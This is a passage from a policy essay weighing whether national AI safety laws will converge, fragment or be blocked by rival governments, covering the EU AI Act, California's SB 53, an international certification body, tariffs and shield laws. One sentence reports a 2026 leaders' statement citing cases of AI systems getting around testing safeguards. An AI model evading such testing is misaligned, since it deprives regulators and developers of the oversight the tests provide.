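| High-risk: government and regional uses, such as policing, education and credit | Probably not | As above |
| General-purpose and foundation models usable in high-risk products | Likely for some | As above |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some | Unclear, partly because California already had a similar law |

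The forecast for general-purpose models depended on whether the final Act would cover them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance would require changes early in training. The Act now covers these models. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree mainly about whether compliance requires changes that early.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU AI Act, but they expected the Act to have some influence on states such as California. They considered it plausible that China would copy parts of it. They were more doubtful that Chinese companies would apply EU rules at home, because most of the dominant ones did little business abroad and the rest already made separate products for foreign markets.

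So far, governments have adopted the topics of the EU's AI rules more readily than the obligations. The *Mapping* study, which covers twenty jurisdictions including the EU, finds that they "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

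### Doubts since 2025

Most of the doubts commentators have raised since 2025 concern the EU's commitment to strict rules. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would delay parts of the AI Act and loosen some data protection rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* attributes the change to worries about innovation and to a "Washington Pull" towards looser American policy. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that the proposal did not go far enough, and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) describes the Commission as moving away from its role as global rule-setter, and Sinha (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda*, considers the consequences for other countries.

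These critics may have overstated the retreat. The European Parliament adopted the AI part of the Omnibus in June 2026, and the duties on frontier models survived. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), whose author wanted deeper cuts, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But the EU has postponed some rules under pressure and can expect more pressure, and developers will take that into account when deciding whether to build their operations around EU law.

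Bradford wrote about the question in the *New York Times* in August 2025, under the headline "Trump Wants to Let A.I. Run Wild. This Might Stop Him". Bradford's CV (2026) also lists a talk that November on the Brussels effect "in a fragmenting world" and an unpublished paper with Eileen Li, *Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit*. Exit is a serious problem for the theory because a company that can credibly threaten to leave Europe may get the rules weakened without leaving.

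### California as the standard-setter

A rival claim is that California now sets the standard. The "California effect" is the older term. The political scientist David Vogel used it in the 1990s to describe the spread of the state's strict environmental rules, especially those on car emissions. Siegmann and Anderljung cite later evidence that countries with more multinational companies and more imports tend to have stricter emission standards. They add that companies have often followed Californian and other American rules abroad and then lobbied governments there to adopt them. For EU rules, researchers had demonstrated this sequence only once, with an environmental management scheme.

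In AI, the best evidence for the claim is New York, whose legislature replaced much of its RAISE Act with California's wording. No government in the *Mapping* study has copied the EU's frontier duties to that extent. California also has power over the developers based there, regardless of their sales. The study itself uses the definition in California's SB 53 to determine which countries host a frontier developer.

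But companies may change their behavior in response to a different law from the one legislators copy. Under Bradford's theory, companies adjust to the strictest rule in a market they will not leave, and EU law is stricter for frontier developers than California's and covers more models.

The two standards also use different categories. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited in the *Mapping* study, found no direct EU counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". If American states copy California while other countries copy the EU, there will be two widely shared standards, and a developer will still need to classify each incident under both.

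### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, two regulators each accept the other's test results, or compliance with the other's comparable rules. Accepting test results is the smaller concession. If France accepts a Korean laboratory's evaluation of a model, the developer avoids a second test, but the result must still satisfy French law. If France accepts compliance with the comparable Korean rule, the developer no longer has to meet the French one. Financial regulators already accept compliance with foreign rules in this way, and call it substituted compliance.

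*Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes convergence through technical standards. Standards bodies would speed up their work on AI and then establish certification as the "unifying layer" between national systems, so that a developer could use the same certificate in South Korea and France.

In some older industries, countries already accept one another's tests and licences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, has testing organisations review one another and bars countries from repeating a test. China accepts foreign aircrew licences if the issuing country applies requirements at least as strict as the international minimum. Governments have not yet agreed on a minimum for frontier AI against which to compare one another's rules.

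### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an institution to set and police that minimum, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries to do the same. They agree on minimum safety standards.
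2. A group of them founds the IAIO, which turns the agreement into detailed standards for AI companies, data centres and regulators. One version would require each country to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
3. The IAIO audits each country. It checks whether the standards are in the country's law and whether the regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified ones.
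5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. To keep its own certificate, a country must have these trade restrictions in its law.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator burdens the government that does it, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. Under this scheme punishment happens by default, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

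Aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. National regulators, not international inspectors, deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues value this because governments with leading AI companies fear that foreign inspectors would take their secrets. A small country that could not afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

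They acknowledge that the strict version requires more political will to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left. Powerful countries also have less of a common interest in AI than in aviation safety, and software is harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane.

It has also become clearer since 2023 that the United States, home to most frontier developers, would fail the IAIO's audit. The IAIO would first look for a national statute, and the United States has only voluntary commitments at the federal level. Certified countries would then have to ban American AI or admit that the certificate meant little, and few governments would choose the ban. The scheme could hold a large group of countries together once the United States had joined, but it offers no obvious way to make the United States join.

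### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to a common technical body is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and investigate why their results differ.

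This lays the groundwork for mutual recognition, because a French regulator has little reason to accept a Korean result if the two countries' institutes would score the same model differently. But the network does not license models or issue binding standards, and most of the institutes have no such powers at home. The *Mapping* study reports that governments gave almost none of the evaluation bodies in its sample the power to act on their findings.

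In September 2026, the leaders of about twenty countries and the EU called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. The United States and China did not sign it (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework the same month (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026).

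The *Mapping* study cites Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared tests that customers and investors come to demand. Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), at the think tank Chatham House, instead believe that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

### Objections and replies

Governments may converge on weak rules. An agreement that needs everyone's consent tends towards what the least willing party will accept, and at present that party may be the United States. Trager and colleagues can reply that their standards are a minimum that countries can exceed, as many do in aviation by adding their own safety requirements for foreign aircraft. The market mechanism does not need consent, since one large strict market is enough. But both replies depend on some large market staying strict,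 and the EU is the only obvious candidate. The objection would become much stronger if the EU dropped its duties on frontier developers.

Copied rules may also lack legitimacy, because the people who live under them had no part in writing them. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 convention on AI, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Five were Latin American and the other six were wealthy. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after it had finished the text.

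Defenders of convergence answer that common standards need only cover dangers every government wants to avoid, such as help with biological weapons, and can leave privacy and speech to each country. Poorer countries are also doing more than copying, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the *Mapping* study's sample. Limiting common standards to shared dangers is a good answer for catastrophic risks, but it does less for customers outside Europe and California, who may find that a model's treatment of political or religious questions reflects European or Californian law.

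A third objection is that developers earn too little in Europe for its rules to shape what they do elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's figure of 15% is from 2022, and the market has changed a great deal since. But even if Europe provides only a small share of a developer's revenue, the developer will stay as long as its profits there exceed the cost of compliance. If a company earns $1.5 billion of its $10 billion revenue in the EU, even compliance costs of $100 million a year are unlikely to drive it out.

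The share matters more for whether the company applies EU rules elsewhere. The cost of building a second version is largely fixed, while the sales lost by offering a restricted version outside Europe grow with the market there. In the earlier example, if sales outside Europe grew tenfold, the annual loss would rise from $60 million to $600 million, and a second version might be worth building. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that make a model noticeably less useful and has little force against security rules, which customers hardly notice.

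### What would refute the prediction

The market argument would fail if leading developers, over several generations of models, sold a safer version of their best model in the EU than elsewhere. It would also fail if they stopped offering their best models in Europe and still prospered. A single late launch in Europe would prove little, since companies delay releases for many reasons.

The argument from agreement would fail if governments with matching rules still refused to accept each other's tests and reports. California and New York already provide some evidence against it, since their laws are nearly identical but neither accepts a report made to the other. If two American states cannot agree to accept each other's reports within a few years, there is little reason to expect the European Union and South Korea to do so.

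## The case that national AI laws will fragment

The argument that national AI laws will fragment depends on governments caring more about controlling AI than about the savings from a single world market. Lancieri and colleagues present it as a game in which governments and companies each choose a move by considering how the others are likely to respond.

### One government and the companies it regulates

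The simplest case involves one government and the companies that sell in its country. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, it usually begins with conduct at home, where it has inspectors and courts and can most easily detect violations.

Each company then complies, evades the law or leaves the market. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still supplying customers in the first country. This is hard for a car maker, because customs officers can seize cars at the port, but much easier for a company that sells an online service. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law arguably did not apply to scanning done in America.

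If companies evade a law, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend the law abroad. The US Congress extended its law in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, in response to a federal appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Investigators with a warrant or subpoena can now obtain data from US-based companies wherever the companies store it.

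The game can end in no regulation, compliance, companies leaving, or a mixture in which some companies comply and the government tolerates noncompliance by the rest. The EU applied the AI Act to foreign providers from the start rather than extending it to them later.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that serving country A is worth 10 to a developer and obeying A's safety law costs 3, so complying yields 7. If the developer serves A without obeying the law, A fines it 20 with probability *p*, so evading the law yields 10 − 20*p* on average. Withdrawing from A yields 0.

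If *p* is 0.2, evasion yields 6 and the developer complies. If *p* is 0.1, evasion yields 8 and the developer evades. The two options yield the same payoff at 0.15, so A can secure compliance by making a fine slightly more likely than that.

Now suppose the developer's home government imposes a penalty of 8 for complying with A's law. Compliance then yields 10 − 3 − 8 = −1.

| | Comply | Evade | Withdraw | Best choice |
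|---|---|---|---|---|
| No home penalty, *p* = 0.1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Evade |
| No home penalty, *p* = 0.2 | 7 | 6 | 0 | Comply |
| Home penalty of 8, *p* = 0.2 | −1 | 6 | 0 | Evade |
| Home penalty of 8, *p* = 0.6 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Withdraw |

The developer now does better by leaving than by complying, so A cannot secure compliance through stricter enforcement. The developer evades the law when *p* is below 0.5 and leaves when it is above 0.5. To restore compliance, A would have to make the law less burdensome to obey or persuade the other government to drop its penalty.

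The example simplifies in several ways. A could order the model off its market instead of fining the developer, who would then lose the whole 10. The probability of a fine depends on whether the developer has assets in A and whether A's government is willing to anger the developer's home government. The home government might threaten a penalty but seldom impose it. The payoffs also include only the developer's money and leave out the harm that A's law was meant to prevent, which could be far greater than 20.

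The most important omission is the effect of other countries' laws. Suppose five countries are each worth 10 to a developer, and each change to its product costs 3. If the five laws are identical and one change satisfies them all, the developer keeps 47. If each country requires a different change, it keeps 35. It stays in all five either way. But suppose a sixth country is worth only 2. The developer gains 2 by entering if that country adopts the common rule, but loses 1 if it requires a different change, so in that case the developer stays out. Small countries are therefore the most likely to lose access to a product by writing unusual rules.

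### Four outcomes for the world

In the full version of the game, governments also respond to one another. Extending a law abroad may provoke retaliation, which helps explain why most laws remain domestic. Companies can also reward a country for regulating lightly. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. This gave the Irish government a reason to keep taxes and regulation low, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar terms.

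The outcome depends on how much governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose when they cannot sell one product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Companies can adapt cheaply, and governments tolerate some evasion | American and European consumer law: similar products, different warranties |
| International harmonisation | Differences are expensive, and governments want similar enough things to settle them | Cooperation on merger review |
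| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | One large market is strict, scale matters to companies, and no other government insists on a laxer rule | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C from the iPhone 15 |
| Global fragmentation (the "Splinternet") | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost in scale | Google and Meta leaving China |

When several local regimes apply, companies' duties mostly add up. The prediction of fragmentation is that companies will build separate products for different markets or leave some markets. Lancieri and colleagues do not think this is always bad, because a country may value its own rules more than the quality and low prices it gives up.

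The Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide, may not work for AI. When the EU required USB-C, Apple could drop its own connector everywhere because no other government cared which one it used. But governments see AI as a security asset, so they care who controls it.

In a summary of the work for *ProMarket*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold said they expected "strategic fragmentation", in which governments assert their independence over resources such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where they benefit, mostly within blocs of allies. Their main example was a January 2025 executive order that rescinded several of the Biden administration's safety measures. They thought it invited companies to move operations to the United States and would encourage China to tighten its control over data and models. They also feared a different kind of harmonisation,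 in which companies persuade every government to regulate very little.

Some of this has held up less well. In the longer article, Lancieri and colleagues suggested that the United States and European countries might harmonise some rules, partly to isolate China. Instead, the American government has pressed Europe to loosen its rules. The governments that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 did so without the United States or China, so any bloc now forming differs from the one the article described.

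### Security, industry and the Chinese market

American export controls now cover AI models as well as chips, as Lawfare notes. A government with this power can decide which countries receive a model, whatever those countries' safety laws require. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, which gave foreign governments a new reason to want models of their own.

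The division between China and the rest of the market is the best evidence for fragmentation. According to Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Google and Meta left China to avoid complying with some of its rules, and OpenAI left in 2024. Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store. The Chinese government limits access to some data about its citizens to companies that share its outlook. China's national technical standards for AI are also mandatory, so they impose requirements across the industry, on top of the rules for particular services (*Aiming for AI Interoperability*). But much of this division comes from control over information, and it began before any country had a frontier safety law. It shows that governments will accept a divided market to keep political control, but they may be less willing to accept one over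 how a developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that governments mean different things by "safety". They measured how often words appeared near one another in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52) in the EU's texts and "robustness" (0.38) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely tied to "stability" (0.24), with links to testing and to filing with the authorities. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different objects, which makes coordination harder than a disagreement over values would.

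The finding is suggestive, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so part of the difference comes from the language. The American texts also include a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Different associations do not make duties incompatible, since a developer can both test a model for robustness and file it with a Chinese regulator.

Fritz and Giardini coded 70 kinds of requirement in 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks and found large differences between governments that share the same stated principles. More than 30% of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with only 15% of the EU's. Accountability made up more than 40% of the EU's requirements. Both require measures against discrimination, but China also requires content moderation, while the EU also requires human oversight. Most of these differences seem to add obligations rather than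 create conflicts. They make compliance expensive, and Fritz and Giardini fear that smaller companies will leave whole markets as a result.

Industrial policy adds to the pressure towards fragmentation. The United States, the EU and China all subsidise companies that make advanced chips on their territory. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that American companies divert engineers and capital into compliance while Chinese competitors bear no comparable burden at home. One of its examples is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, so the complaint is not mainly about safety. Lawfare treats the belief that domestic regulation holds an AI industry back as a fallacy, and China's own rules make it hard to accept that Chinese companies bear no comparable burden. The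 complaint still matters politically, because governments that believe it will see foreign AI laws as attacks on their industry.

Regimes can also diverge unintentionally. The *Mapping* study reports Christoph's argument that companies facing vague rules build temporary compliance systems around their own interpretation, and that these become entrenched as separate systems for each country that are costly to merge. Vague definitions make this more likely. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the study that define general-purpose AI, fifteen do so by describing the model or the content it produces. Such descriptions are harder to align than compute thresholds, which only require governments to agree on a number.

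Still, ten of the study's twenty jurisdictions have no binding rule for general-purpose AI in force. A developer can ignore differences between voluntary guidelines, so the market is less split than one would guess from the number of documents governments publish.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that weaker rules apply to it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* lists lawful ways of doing this under the EU AI Act. A company could run a hiring system outside the EU and have a recruiter there read its recommendations before sending a decision to an employer in Germany. It could then argue that only a human judgement had entered the EU. Another company might sell an educational product as a general-purpose model, because the Act imposes heavier duties on AI systems designed for education.

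The catalogue is mostly predictions. Few companies had yet had reason to avoid the Act, so many of the catalogue's examples come from other fields, such as seed producers who used radiation to create new crops outside the EU's rules on genetic modification. It also cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and raise development costs by up to 17%. These costs might tempt a start-up to avoid the Act, but €400,000 is trivial to a frontier developer.

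Frontier developers also have fewer ways to escape regulation by moving. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers may leave countries that require strict stress tests for countries that do not, making it a competitive advantage to avoid safety rules. Moving would not free them from the EU's safety duties, which apply to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. It might help with copyright, because the EU AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers training done abroad.

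Companies may gain more from threatening to move than from moving. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies used fears about the innovation race to get California's governor to veto a stricter safety bill in 2024, and that European companies used international competition to make the AI Act more favorable to them.

### When differences weaken safety

Differences between national AI laws do little harm when each country bears the consequences of its own choice and developers can meet every rule. If one country requires labels on generated images and its neighbour does not, the neighbour's residents get the rule their legislature chose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes international coordination on existential risks, basic rights and interoperability, with societies free to experiment with the rest. It also describes overlapping authorities as a source of resilience. A Korean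 regulator might, for instance, notice a danger that a European one had missed.

Differences between national AI laws become dangerous when one country's weak rules expose people in another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that even countries with strong regulation remain exposed, because AI systems depend on data flows, infrastructure and supply chains that cross borders. Even if a country requires thorough testing of every model sold to its hospitals, an attacker abroad can still hack those hospitals with an untested model.

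Differences in incident reporting rules can weaken safety even when every government has the same goal. Fritz and Giardini note that the rules differ on when a company must report, what it must include and whom it must tell. In Brazil and the EU, reports under AI law add to those that cybersecurity and data protection law already require. Staff may therefore spend the first days of an incident filling in forms instead of containing it.

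The reports may also fail to reveal a pattern. The *Mapping* study found that each reporting duty covers only what a single company or agency controls, so nobody has to report a harm that becomes visible only across several models or uses. If criminals used the same technique on five models in five countries and did little damage each time, each regulator might dismiss its case as minor.

### Can regulators learn from variety?

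Some writers welcome fragmentation because it lets governments try different rules and copy the ones that work. *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, by the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2025), makes this case for the American states. By October 2025, legislators in 42 states had introduced 210 AI bills aimed at the private sector. Zhang calls the states "laboratories of governance" and thinks their differences will stay manageable because companies will adopt the strictest workable standard, and states that want investment will avoid rules that drive companies away. A centralised system like China's can act faster, but its mistakes affect the whole country at once.

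Zhang's argument supports variety as a stage on the way to common rules. If differing laws tend to converge, as Zhang believes, fragmentation will not last. The argument is also weaker for countries than for American states, which share a federal constitution and a Congress that can impose a common rule when experiments go badly.

Gasser (2024), in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, supports experimentation provided regulators can learn from one another. They probably can for AI in banks, clinics and city governments, where mistakes are frequent enough to study and mostly affect people nearby. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is referring to this kind of use when it says that fragmentation is not a failure.

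Learning which rules work is much harder for catastrophic risks. A country that has had no catastrophe may owe that to its rules or to luck. Tests do not settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the validity of benchmarks is often hard to judge, and that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming (having testers search a model for weaknesses) gives reproducible results. Regulators therefore struggle to tell which country's rules made models safer.

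A failed experiment may also hurt people who never agreed to take part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts AI with building codes and seat belts, which governments can regulate within a fixed area. A seat belt protects its wearer whatever other drivers do, but nobody can opt out of the effects of widely used AI systems on society.

Governments could get some of the benefits of variety without waiting for a catastrophe if they made their rules easier to compare. Singapore's media regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have published a table that matches corresponding parts of their voluntary AI frameworks. United Nations University proposes that developers carry "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model, which could let regulators with different rules work from the same evidence.

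### How the forecast could fail

Lancieri and colleagues say that broad harmonisation would require a change in what governments want, such as a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. Their forecast is otherwise hard to refute because it allows for "occasional bursts of cooperation", so almost any mixture of agreement and disagreement would fit it.

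A stricter test would look at the areas where they expect governments to insist on independence. The forecast would be wrong if the United States, the EU and China accepted common binding rules on computing infrastructure or training data and kept them through a serious trade dispute. A shared statement of principles would be weak evidence against the forecast, since Fritz and Giardini found that governments with the same principles wrote very different rules.

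Developers' behaviour offers an earlier test. If more countries pass binding laws and the leading developers still sell the same models with the same safeguards in America, Europe and Asia for several generations, the world has multiple local regimes whose differences were easy to accommodate. If developers instead begin training separate models for separate blocs, and customers in one bloc cannot buy some models sold in another, fragmentation will have affected the models themselves, not only the paperwork.

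## The case that governments will block each other's AI laws

Neutralisation is the prediction that governments will stop tolerating each other's AI laws, which need not happen for regimes to fragment. Governments would punish companies for obeying a foreign AI law, refuse to let their courts enforce it, or retaliate until the other government gave way. Britain did something like this in 1980, when it passed a statute to protect its companies from American antitrust claims.

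Some people who predict this conflict also want it. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, published the first draft of a "shield" law against foreign censorship in October 2025. Byrne (2026), in *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*, suggests that if Congress and the states are ambitious enough, shield laws may come to matter as much to American internet companies as the European and British rules they are meant to counter. This is partly a forecast and partly a call to action. Allaire (2026), in *Wyoming’s GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, also expects the dispute over online speech to grow, but does not campaign for either side.

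### The argument for blocking

The argument starts from sovereignty. A website with American owners and servers may still owe duties to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, if enough people in Britain visit it. Ofcom had sent 197 formal information notices to businesses with US addresses by April 2026, according to the office of Rep. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). Davidson argues that foreign governments "have no business policing the speech of American citizens".

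The second ground for blocking foreign laws is free speech. Large platforms usually write one set of rules for the whole world, so a European demand can change what people in Ohio can read. *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, calls this the Brussels effect. Advocates of convergence hope the same effect will spread safety rules.

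Jamieson Greer, who heads the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), also complains that the EU targets the most competitive American companies. According to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), EU fines on Google alone add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. But American companies dominate digital markets, so even a neutral rule would fall mainly on them. TikTok's Chinese owner also met the size thresholds for large platforms in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). No European company is comparable to Google, so it is hard to know whether the EU would fine one as heavily.

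Finally, Americans cannot vote out the officials who make and enforce these rules. This objection is weak against rules for products sold in Europe, since anyone who sells abroad accepts laws made by other people's representatives. It is stronger when a European rule changes the product that Americans get. Europeans can make the same complaint about the American export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

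The free-speech argument is much weaker for AI safety, because a duty to protect a model's weights from theft does not restrict what anyone can say. The arguments from sovereignty and accountability apply better, but anyone making them must address the harm that a dangerous Californian model could do to people outside California.

### Warning companies that comply

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The letter warned that obeying foreign governments may violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

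Under Ferguson's reading of the section, a company might be deceiving its customers if it promises them strong encryption and then weakens it to satisfy a foreign government, or if it censors them for that reason without telling them clearly. It might also be treating them unfairly if it applies a foreign country's legal requirements to people outside that country, even if it has deceived nobody.

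The unfairness theory directly challenges the Brussels effect. Ferguson suggests that foreign governments might be counting on companies to simplify compliance by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions". If the FTC won a case on this theory, companies that adopted the strictest rule worldwide would face a legal risk in the United States.

But the letter is only a warning, and its key sentences use "may" and "might". A company can answer the deception theory by telling its users about the foreign rule. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

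### Closing American courts to foreign orders

Byrne's shield law grew out of a dispute between Ofcom and the message board 4chan. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information about the risk of illegal content. 4chan sued Ofcom in an American federal court, Ofcom claimed the immunity that foreign governments usually have there, and the case stalled. Byrne, who represents 4chan, proposed a law to remove that immunity and let American companies claim at least $10 million for each act of foreign censorship.

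Wyoming's legislators took up the idea as the Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion (GRANITE) Act. Supporters describe its two parts as a shield and a sword:

- **Shield.** Wyoming's courts could not enforce foreign judgments based on constitutionally protected speech, and state employees could not help foreign authorities to pursue such cases. Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) also lets people sue the state if it cooperates anyway.
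- **Sword.** A company could sue the foreign regulator for at least $1 million per violation, or 10% of the company's annual US-related revenue. The court would presume the foreign law unconstitutional, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise.

The Wyoming bill's right to sue foreign governments was probably unusable. Federal law governs foreign states' immunity, which a state cannot change, and Wyoming's legislators chose to defer to it. Allaire reports that the committee chairman said this left him unable to explain what the bill would accomplish. The state House passed the bill by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026, but the Senate ran out of time. A redraft for 2027 drops the right to sue, according to Byrne's tracker.

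Two federal bills followed. The first, a federal GRANITE Act introduced on 27 August 2026, would bar American courts from enforcing foreign orders that conflict with the First Amendment. It would also remove foreign states' immunity in such cases, but a company could win only a declaration that the order is unenforceable. Davidson introduced the second, the HOMEFRONT Act, on 8 September. It would stop American agencies from helping with foreign censorship investigations, forbid extradition, and let Americans sue the foreign regulator. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10309* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

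Supporters cite the SPEECH Act of 2010 as the precedent. It stopped American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, and Congress passed it unanimously. Britain reformed its libel law three years later, but Allaire notes that people still dispute how much the American statute contributed.

Other measures target individual officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four other Europeans. The *No Censors on our Shores Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress that a House committee approved in amended form in April, would exclude or deport any foreign official who censors American speech.

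### Threatening the EU with tariffs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering people towards its own services. The next day President Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation into European fines on American companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties would "be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

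By mid-November, USTR had not formally opened that investigation, which requires a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), updated on 2 November, lists six investigations since 2025, and none concerns the EU's digital rules. USTR's press releases up to 19 November do not announce one either. In August, Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) still said the agency "may initiate" it.

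Two real investigations that include the EU are easy to confuse with the one Trump announced. USTR opened both in March 2026. One concerns excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, and the other concerns the alleged failure of 60 economies to keep out goods made with forced labour. The forced-labour case produced a 10% tariff on European goods, which was unrelated to Google but took effect on 24 July, the day of Trump's announcement. The administration wanted both cases to lead to tariffs that would replace those the Supreme Court had struck down.

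The threat over digital rules is still credible. In July 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods after an investigation that covered digital trade along with deforestation, ethanol and other complaints. USTR has also threatened European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among them, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. But a new tariff could upset the 2025 US-EU trade deal, which gives Washington a reason to keep threatening without acting.

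### China's rules against foreign law

China has had a general blocking instrument since 9 January 2021, when its Ministry of Commerce issued rules on the "unjustified" extraterritorial application of foreign law. They work in four steps:

1. A Chinese company that a foreign law prevents from doing normal business with a third country must report this to the ministry within 30 days.
2. A group of government departments decides whether the foreign law is unjustified. It considers international law, China's sovereignty and security, and the company's interests.
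3. The ministry can then issue an order that forbids compliance with the foreign law. A company may apply for an exemption.
4. If someone obeys the foreign law anyway and a Chinese company loses money as a result, that company can sue in a Chinese court.

This is a full blocking statute because it can make it illegal to obey a foreign law. A company that the ministry orders not to comply with a foreign law cannot count on a foreign court to excuse its noncompliance. Still, the ministry issued no such order in the statute's first four years. The drafters had American sanctions in mind, especially those that punish Chinese companies for trading with countries such as Iran.

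China's legislature passed a stronger statute, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, in June 2021, and the government issued detailed rules for applying it in March 2025. The law forbids anyone to carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by foreign states against Chinese citizens and organisations. A foreign ban on Chinese models might count as such a measure, but a testing duty that applies equally to American, French and Chinese developers would be much harder to classify as one.

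### Could these measures reach an AI safety order?

Suppose the Commission orders an American developer to secure its model's weights, run more tests, hand over the results, and make the model refuse certain questions about viruses.

| Measure | On whom it acts | Could it reach the order? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC letters | The company | Only the refusals, and only if they also affect Americans |
| GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills | American courts and agencies, and the foreign regulator | Perhaps the refusals, and less plausibly the handing over of results |
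| Section 301 | The foreign country's exporters | Yes, all of it |
| China's 2021 rules | Companies in China | Not directly, since the order does not restrict trade with a third country |

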